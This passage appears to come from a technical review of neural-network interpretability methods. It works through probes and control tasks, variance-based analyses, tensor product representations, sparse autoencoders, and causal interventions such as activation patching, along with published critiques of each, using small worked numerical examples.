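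*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a probe that judges if a statement is true picks up the same features that the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses to answer. The researchers split the probe's direction into many smaller features, then ranked these by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The two rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.10). Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

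### Control tasks

A probe is itself a learner, and a powerful one can reach high accuracy by memorising. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, the probe only has to recognise "dog" in the activations and remember the label. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept in every context. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success on the control task is due to the probe. They defined

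selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of only 5 points, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on parts of speech. They argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the vectors it is given.

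Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language, because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the measure that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used for generalisation, so that probes that learn quickly score better.

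Control tasks still prevent false discoveries. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes probes with hidden layers that were trained to read an object's colour from the activations of six language models. The correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82 per cent of the time in every model, but the control probe did as well or better in all six. In two versions of the model Gemma, however, the real probe did far better than the control at reading the category a word belongs to, scoring at least 0.93 while the control scored at most 0.20.

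### Does a feature have one direction?

A linear probe also presupposes that the network encodes a feature along one direction, whatever else is in the input. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured how far this holds. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Let u_red be the difference between the average activations for red squares and for red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue objects. Their score is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors:

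α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

If α is 1, "square" has the same direction in both colours. If it is 0, the two directions are unrelated, and a probe trained on red objects is useless for blue ones. In between, the error of the transferred probe is approximately

Φ(−α ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where σ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With ‖u_blue‖/2σ = 2, for instance, the error is 2 per cent for α = 1, 16 per cent for α = 0.5 and 50 per cent for α = 0.

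Earlier theories had predicted that training ends with α = 1. Yang and colleagues solved a simplified network exactly, and found that α instead approaches

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how strongly the inputs vary with the combination of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the target outputs. If νₓν_y = 1/9, α ends at 0.5. The scale of the initial weights controls the highest α reached during training, but not its final value. In a convolutional network trained on pictures of simple objects, α rose and then fell, settling well below 1. Nonlinear steps weaken the alignment, and removing such steps improved the transfer of probes in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

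Linear encoding is therefore a matter of degree. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps recovered a concept's parent category in four language models, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. Changing the activations along the same directions had much less reliable effects, especially in Qwen3 14B. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that constraints of the architecture make linear readouts succeed. If that is right, a preference for linear codes would be innate in the sense used here, and finding such a code in a trained network would be little evidence of what the network had learned from its data.

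### An easy and a hard feature

Researchers often don't know which properties to probe for, so a common first step is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers usually keep the first few directions and plot the inputs along them. This assumes that whatever matters most in the network's computation also varies most.

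Lampinen, Chan and Hermann built networks that violate this assumption. They trained a plain layered network on lists of 32 binary inputs and asked for two separate outputs:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Five of the inputs, A, W, X, Y and Z, determine the outputs, and the rest are noise. The easy feature copies one of these five, while the hard feature depends on whether an odd number of the other four are on. Each feature determines exactly one output, so both play the same part in the network's task. After training, the network got both right on every new example.

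The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the second-to-last layer each feature explained. They predicted the activations h(xᵢ), with their average subtracted, from the feature's value f(xᵢ) by linear regression and computed

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖Wf(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ)‖²

where W is here the matrix of regression coefficients. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

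A two-unit code shows how this can happen in a network that performs perfectly. The first unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature then explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90 per cent of the variance and the hard feature 10 per cent, but the next layer can decode both without error.

A plot of the real network's first two principal components showed two clusters of inputs, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four components. Training a network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

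The researchers confirmed that the network used the low-variance signal. Shifting the activations along a feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing the other answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift.

### Comparing two networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare two networks even if they have different numbers of units. For a shared set of inputs, it computes the distance between each pair of activation vectors within each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation is high when inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

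We can work this out by hand for the four binary inputs. The table gives the distances for networks A and B, which both compute exclusive-or, and for a third network whose single hidden unit counts how many inputs are on.

| Pair of inputs | A | B | Counting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2.24 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
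| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is −0.89 between A and B, which do the same task, and 0.97 between A and the counting network, which do different tasks. The high RSA score reflects a real similarity, because A counts its inputs as an intermediate step. But anyone who used the score to judge whether two networks compute the same function would be wrong about both pairs.

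Lampinen and colleagues found the same thing when they compared networks they had trained on pairs of features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. The pattern was similar when they used angles instead of ordinary distances. A network trained on one easy and one hard feature looked very much like one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone.

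They traced the gap between easy and hard features to two causes, the first of which is the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

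The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. All simple codes for a copied input are equivalent up to a linear transformation, but A and B show that this is not true of exclusive-or. A network may mix several such codes, so that much of its activity helps compute the hard feature without varying in step with the feature's final value. To include this activity, the researchers predicted the activations from the full pattern of relevant inputs (one of 16 for four inputs) instead of the feature's value. This alone left a large gap, but combining it with teaching the hard feature first closed the gap completely, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

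Factors other than difficulty also affected how much variance a feature explained. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to explain more. The direction of the bias also depended on the architecture. In pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape more strongly, although colour was still the easiest feature for them to learn.

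In their 2025 discussion of these experiments, Lampinen and colleagues still see some use in such analysis. The features it finds are real and affect behaviour, and two networks with similar activations usually share some of their computation. Representing a feature strongly in one stage of training can also create a preference for it in the next. When the researchers trained a new classifier on a network's activations, with labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well, the classifier relied more on the easy one if both were highly predictive.

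The researchers doubt that this kind of analysis can be complete. They found the scattered codes for the hard feature only because they already knew which inputs it depended on. A measure that ignored variance would not solve the problem, since most dimensions of the activations in their simple network had no effect on its outputs. Interventions help only partly, because people mostly intervene on features they have already found. The researchers recommend describing behaviour as fully as possible and then checking whether the known features account for all of it. For a linguist looking for syntax trees, a plot organised by word identity is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent phrase structure, which could well be one of the harder features.

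### Tensor products

A linguist usually has a definite structure in mind, and then there is a more direct test. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described tensor product representations, a way to store a symbolic structure in a vector. One divides the structure into roles, such as "subject" and "object", and the fillers that occupy them, such as "dogs" and "cats". Each role and each filler gets a vector. One multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the results:

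S = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The product f ⊗ r is a table whose entries are every number in f times every number in r.

Take "dogs chase cats", leaving out the verb. Let dogs be (1, 2), cats (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The two products and their sum, written row by row, are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| dogs ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| cats ⊗ object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
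| Sum | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

For "cats chase dogs", the same procedure gives the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Adding the word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

To find the subject, we use a vector whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, which here is (½, ½). Its inner products with the rows of the sum are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which give (1, 2), the vector for dogs. In the same way, (½, −½) recovers (3, 1), the vector for cats. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. Roles can also be places in a tree, such as "left branch of the right branch". One can therefore store the same words as a tree or as a flat chain by choosing different roles.

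In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky (2018) turned this into a test for trained networks. They trained a second network, which could compute only sums of filler-role products, to reproduce the vectors of an existing recurrent network. If it succeeds with a given set of roles, the original vectors behave as if they had that structure. On artificial data, it could closely approximate the vectors of networks that process a sequence in order and of those that follow a tree. Of the methods that only observe activations, this one addresses Dunbar's implementational mapping problem most directly.

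Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, repeated the test with newer models. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, and approximated each network's final hidden state h by

ĥ = W vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where vec writes the table as one long vector, and the roles are the six positions. The approximation explained 94 per cent of the variance. As a stronger check, they handed ĥ instead of h to the part of the network that produces the output, and it still gave the right sequence 99.97 per cent of the time. The missing 6 per cent of the variance hardly mattered for behaviour.

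Zhang and McCoy then applied the tensor product approximation to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". With the roles subject, verb and object, it explained over 90 per cent of the variance in three models designed to represent whole texts, and over 60 per cent in three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Tensor products also explain why linear probes work, because recovering a filler from its role is a linear operation. Probes that Zhang and McCoy built directly from the approximation did about as well as trained ones.

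These results support a structure of roles and fillers, but do not yet support a tree structure. Every sentence had the same frame, so the subject was always the second word, and the roles "subject" and "second word" fit equally well. The researchers also chose the roles by hand. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, W can map every pair to its own unrelated vector, and a good fit then shows only that the pairs' contributions are additive. A test for trees would need sentences in which the same grammatical role appears in different positions, and a comparison of how well grammatical roles and positions fit.

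Such a control is necessary because sentence vectors can look more structured than they are. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues studied a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 85 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for a model that averaged the word vectors and so ignored word order. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that averaging also loses information about the words themselves, so such a lead does not prove that a network encodes relations between words, as researchers often assumed. They wrote pairs that word information alone cannot separate, such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man" and its reverse, and concluded that the network relied on heuristics instead of a systematic rule.

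### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without any labels or proposed structure. It is a small network that takes an activation vector h and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction, and each entry of z, called a latent, says how much of that direction to use. Training minimises the average of

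‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by a constant λ, and pushes most of them to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers then collect the texts on which a latent is most active, and usually have a language model write a short description of what those texts have in common.

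Even if networks store features in superposition, as the method assumes, the true features do not always give the lowest loss. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, features 1 and 2 together give the vector (½, √3/2), which has length 1. Describing it with the two true directions incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a dictionary with an extra direction for "1 and 2 together" reduces this to λ. If the two features often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning the combination as if it were a feature.

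### Do the same features come back?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different features, which should not happen if both recover one true list of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. For a smaller dictionary on the 160-million-parameter model Pythia, 42 per cent were shared, and after nine runs about 35 per cent of a run's latents appeared in none of the others.

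Separate runs had a smaller share of their latents in common when the dictionaries were larger, and a greater share when training was longer. Autoencoders with the λ penalty were more stable across runs than TopK ones. Many latents that appeared in only one run had clear descriptions, so a clear description doesn't mean that another run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but doesn't provide a list of the features that the model truly uses.

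Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared, using a somewhat looser rule for a match. Latents reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average, though most recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstructing the activations or predicting the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases.

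The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run. An autoencoder may thus find the right subspace but choose different axes within it, much as one can rotate a two-feature code without losing information. A researcher could still trust that the subspace matters without trusting any single direction in it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most K features from a dictionary of M, that the features' directions are separated enough for the features to be recoverable, and that the inputs cover every combination of features richly enough. Under these assumptions, they prove that the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer features per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many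 for some inputs.

Combined features are inefficient in such a world. A single word for "tree by a pavement" saves effort when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes that word plus another for "no pavement". The theory predicts that a small autoencoder finds the most common true features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features from a dictionary of some 4,000 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

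Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that such features exist, since real activations might not meet its assumptions. The overlap between autoencoders is hard to explain if their features are arbitrary, but the recurring features might come from the structure of the text instead of anything the model has learned.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Training an autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing can separate these two explanations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights were random. To score the latents, they had a language model describe each one and then use the description to recognise where the latent was active. Scores for the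 random models were often close to those for the trained ones, particularly at the larger sizes. They fell near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

Random networks preserve much of the structure of their input, so an autoencoder can find a latent in them for, say, one particular word. In the later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a growing variety of words, while those of the random models stayed tied to one or a few, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

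agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post, blames the automatic descriptions more than the autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) partly bears this out. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, autoencoders did only slightly better on the trained than on the random version when judged by automatic descriptions, but clearly better on most tests that used labelled concepts. One of those tests, though, favoured the random network.

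Researchers can also make the dictionary random instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at their random initial values and trained the rest on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. In their best baseline, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

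| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly fixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept in one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This baseline still allows some learning, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. When the directions were completely fixed, variance explained dropped to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score in another fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helps, but it raises the standard scores very little. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers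 evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

Autoencoders have also done badly against simple methods when the concept is known in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on the autoencoder latents and five kinds of probe on the raw activations, then used held-out data to choose the best method for each task. With plenty of examples, including the autoencoder probes among the options made the results slightly worse. Including them brought no average gain when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

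*Position* (2025), which recommends autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, accepts these results but argues that they don't settle the matter. It argues that someone who can already label a concept doesn't need a dictionary, but that a probe can't suggest a concept nobody has thought of. This is a fair reply, and it applies to hidden preferences because we may not know what to look for.

For discovery, however, the most serious failure is to miss a feature altogether. Korznikov and colleagues tested for this with artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features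 were the most common ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann had warned in 2024 that the reconstruction term favours features with high variance. In their experiment, the hard feature explained 5 per cent of the variance but determined half of the network's outputs. According to agarriga, current autoencoders explain about 80 per cent of the variance in a language model's activations, so a feature like that could lie entirely in the unexplained part.

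## Changing activation vectors to test what they encode

A probe or an autoencoder can find information in activation vectors whether or not the network uses it. To test whether the network does, researchers change the activations partway through a computation and observe the output. The most informative change is usually a swap, called an interchange intervention or activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its activations with those from a second input, the source. If the network uses a proposed representation, we can predict its answer after the swap.

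### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then checks whether both are 1. The network has two hidden units and no nonlinear step between them and the output:

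h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees. A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs.

To test whether h₁ stores V₁, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If we copy V₁ from source to base, the algorithm has V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1, so it gives "true". The middle column of the table shows what happens when we copy h₁ in the network. For the last column, we undo the rotation with y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, copy y₁, and rotate back.

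| | Copying h₁ | Copying y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | h = (−0.34, 0.94) | y = (0, 1) |
| Source (1, 1) | h = (0.60, 1.28) | y = (1, 1) |
| After the swap | h = (0.60, 0.94) | y = (1, 1), so h = (0.60, 1.28) |
| Network's output | −0.26, false | 0.08, true |
| Algorithm's output | true | true |

There are 16 possible pairs of base and source. When we copy h₁, the network disagrees with the algorithm only on the pair in the table, but that one disagreement shows that h₁ does not store V₁. When we copy y₁, they agree on all 16 pairs, so the network contains V₁ along a direction that doesn't match any single unit.

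An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In symbols, for every input x and intervention i,

τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

where N_i is the network under the intervention, A_τ(i) is the algorithm under the corresponding one, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The function that turns activations into the algorithm's variables, here the rotation from h to y, is the alignment map. Since a perfect match is rare in practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It is 94 per cent for h₁ and 100 per cent for y₁.

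### Searching for the right directions

We knew the angle in this example. For a trained network, Geiger and colleagues find the rotation by gradient descent, a method they call distributed alignment search. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy. A swap then changes the base's activations to

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

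where R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only R, so that the network's output after each swap comes as close as possible to the algorithm's. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures the accuracy on swaps that played no part in this training. Geiger and colleagues' own tables give accuracy on the training data.

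Their main test was a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The network takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to output true if both pairs, (w, x) and (y, z), match or if neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms that solve the task perfectly, so the network's answers alone could not distinguish them. The table gives the best accuracy for each.

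| Intermediate variables | Rotation, layer 1 | Groups of units, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is w = x? Is y = z? | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Is w = x? | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Which object is w? | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, because a network that computes both comparisons also computes the first comparison. The third algorithm does no better than guessing. Without a rotation, the researchers would have missed the structure altogether.

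Geiger and colleagues then checked whether the dimensions for "w = x" store the comparison itself or only the two objects, from which later layers could compute it. A second search within those dimensions, for the identity of w, reached only 0.51. They conclude that the network carries out a tree-structured algorithm. Dunbar thought nobody had a standard for making this kind of claim.

The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second passed with 100 per cent accuracy, but the second search split it into the identities of the two words with up to 98 per cent accuracy. The model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so a perfect score does not rule out a simpler representation than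 the one proposed.

### Many explanations of one small network

A perfect score singles out an explanation only if no other explanation also gets a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for such competing explanations by exhaustive search on a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute exclusive-or.

They first ran every possible circuit of the network on its own and found 85 that computed exclusive-or without error. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that could represent each variable. Both algorithms reached 100 per cent interchange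 intervention accuracy, and the search found 159 perfect ways to assign variables to groups of units. Unlike the hand-built networks A and B, which computed exclusive-or by different algorithms, this single network passed as an implementation of two.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

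These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two different groups of units counts as two explanations. Exclusive-or also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests could rule out few explanations. But the researchers found no obvious way to choose among the rest. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

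Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the system. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This reply suits an engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes. But if an explanation without a tree passes all the same tests, the reply is less useful to a linguist who wants to know whether a network has learned a tree.

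### When the map does the work

Rotations are a narrow class of alignment maps, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Networks may encode some features nonlinearly, which is a good reason to try more flexible maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes the search for a map in terms of any learnable, invertible function.

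Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, in the sense that all swaps match, provided that five assumptions hold:

- One could number the possible inputs one by one, as with finite strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
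- In every layer, for every possible output, there is some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption fails for the small network A, which has the same hidden activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sutter and colleagues showed that the assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.

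The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have and write these values into separate coordinates. A swap then creates a combination of values that may not belong to any real input. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, and by the third assumption it can use activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Activations vary continuously, while the inputs form a list, so there is room for every entry in the table. The network only has to give different inputs different activations. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

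The theorem might not matter in practice if nobody could find such maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps, built as reversible neural networks, on two tasks. On the four-object task, accuracy had dropped in layer 3 with rotations. The flexible maps removed that drop and reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A random model cannot complete the sentences, so it does not even meet the fifth assumption. The map itself had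 learned the task and was using the model to store the inputs.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss nonlinear features, but with no limit on the maps, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and did not settle it. Rotations can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a rotation could raise the accuracy of an untrained network if its hidden layer was far larger than its 16-dimensional input, because there were then many random mechanisms to search through.

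### Illusions

Even a single direction can mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda gave the example of a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The first unit has the value x, the second is always 0, and the third is x again. The output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base activations gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

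The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 when the network runs normally. The swap still works perfectly, as if this direction stored x, because it carries a difference in the first unit over to the second, which can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions and proposed a test for them. The test removes whatever part of the direction has no effect on the result of applying the next weights, then checks whether the swap still works with the rest.

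*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to the third unit, which does carry x to the output. The part of its direction that the next weights do not ignore is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test gives the wrong verdict on a correct direction. This happens only if the shortened direction is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length 1 to make the drop larger, but the swap then gives exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so in this example the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two.

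Wu and colleagues reply more broadly that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and that a method for studying networks should be able to detect this. They also question the evidence from real models. On GPT-2, with the same kind of sentence completion that Sutter and colleagues later used, the suspicious directions were at most 4.2 per cent accurate, while the model itself was right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find anything. When they searched in the main vector that runs through the layers, they reached 70 per cent. Another of the disputed experiments searched with a single pair of facts and did not test the result on new ones. A direction found this way may only make the model return the source's answer.

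### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) revived the worry in *Parasite Features* with a version that does not need an idle unit. A parasite feature joins two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. One separates the inputs into two classes, and the other steers the output.

Their example starts from a language model that gives singular subjects singular verbs. They add a unit whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The unit connects to nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The algorithm "if the subject is feminine, use a plural verb" is a false description of the new model. Suppose, for illustration, that singular subjects have the value −0.5 along the direction that controls the verb, and that the verb becomes plural above 0. If we list the gender unit first, the vector for "the man next to the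 counter" is (−1, −0.5) and the vector for "the woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5).

We swap along the direction halfway between the two, (1, 1)/√2. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the activations move by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". If we exchange the base and source, the activations move to (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is". Whenever the two sentences differ in gender, the source's gender determines the verb, as the false algorithm predicts, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

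Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the classes are compact enough. Let the two classes lie more than *d* on either side of zero along the separating direction, and let *w* be the greatest spread within a class. Along the steering direction, let *s* be the threshold for changing the output, *m* the largest value that occurs, and *g* the smallest distance from any value to a threshold. The map multiplies differences between inputs by some factor k and adds them to the steering direction. A swap between classes has to cross from as far as −m to beyond s, so 2dk must be at least m + s. A swap within a class must not cross a threshold, so wk must stay below g. A suitable k exists if

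g/w > (m + s)/(2d)

They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In real models, researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map of two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, this produced a strong apparent effect of the subject's gender on the verb's number, without an added unit. A rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. It is implausible that the model chooses the verb's number by the subject's gender, because the unaltered model continues "the woman next to the counter" with "is".

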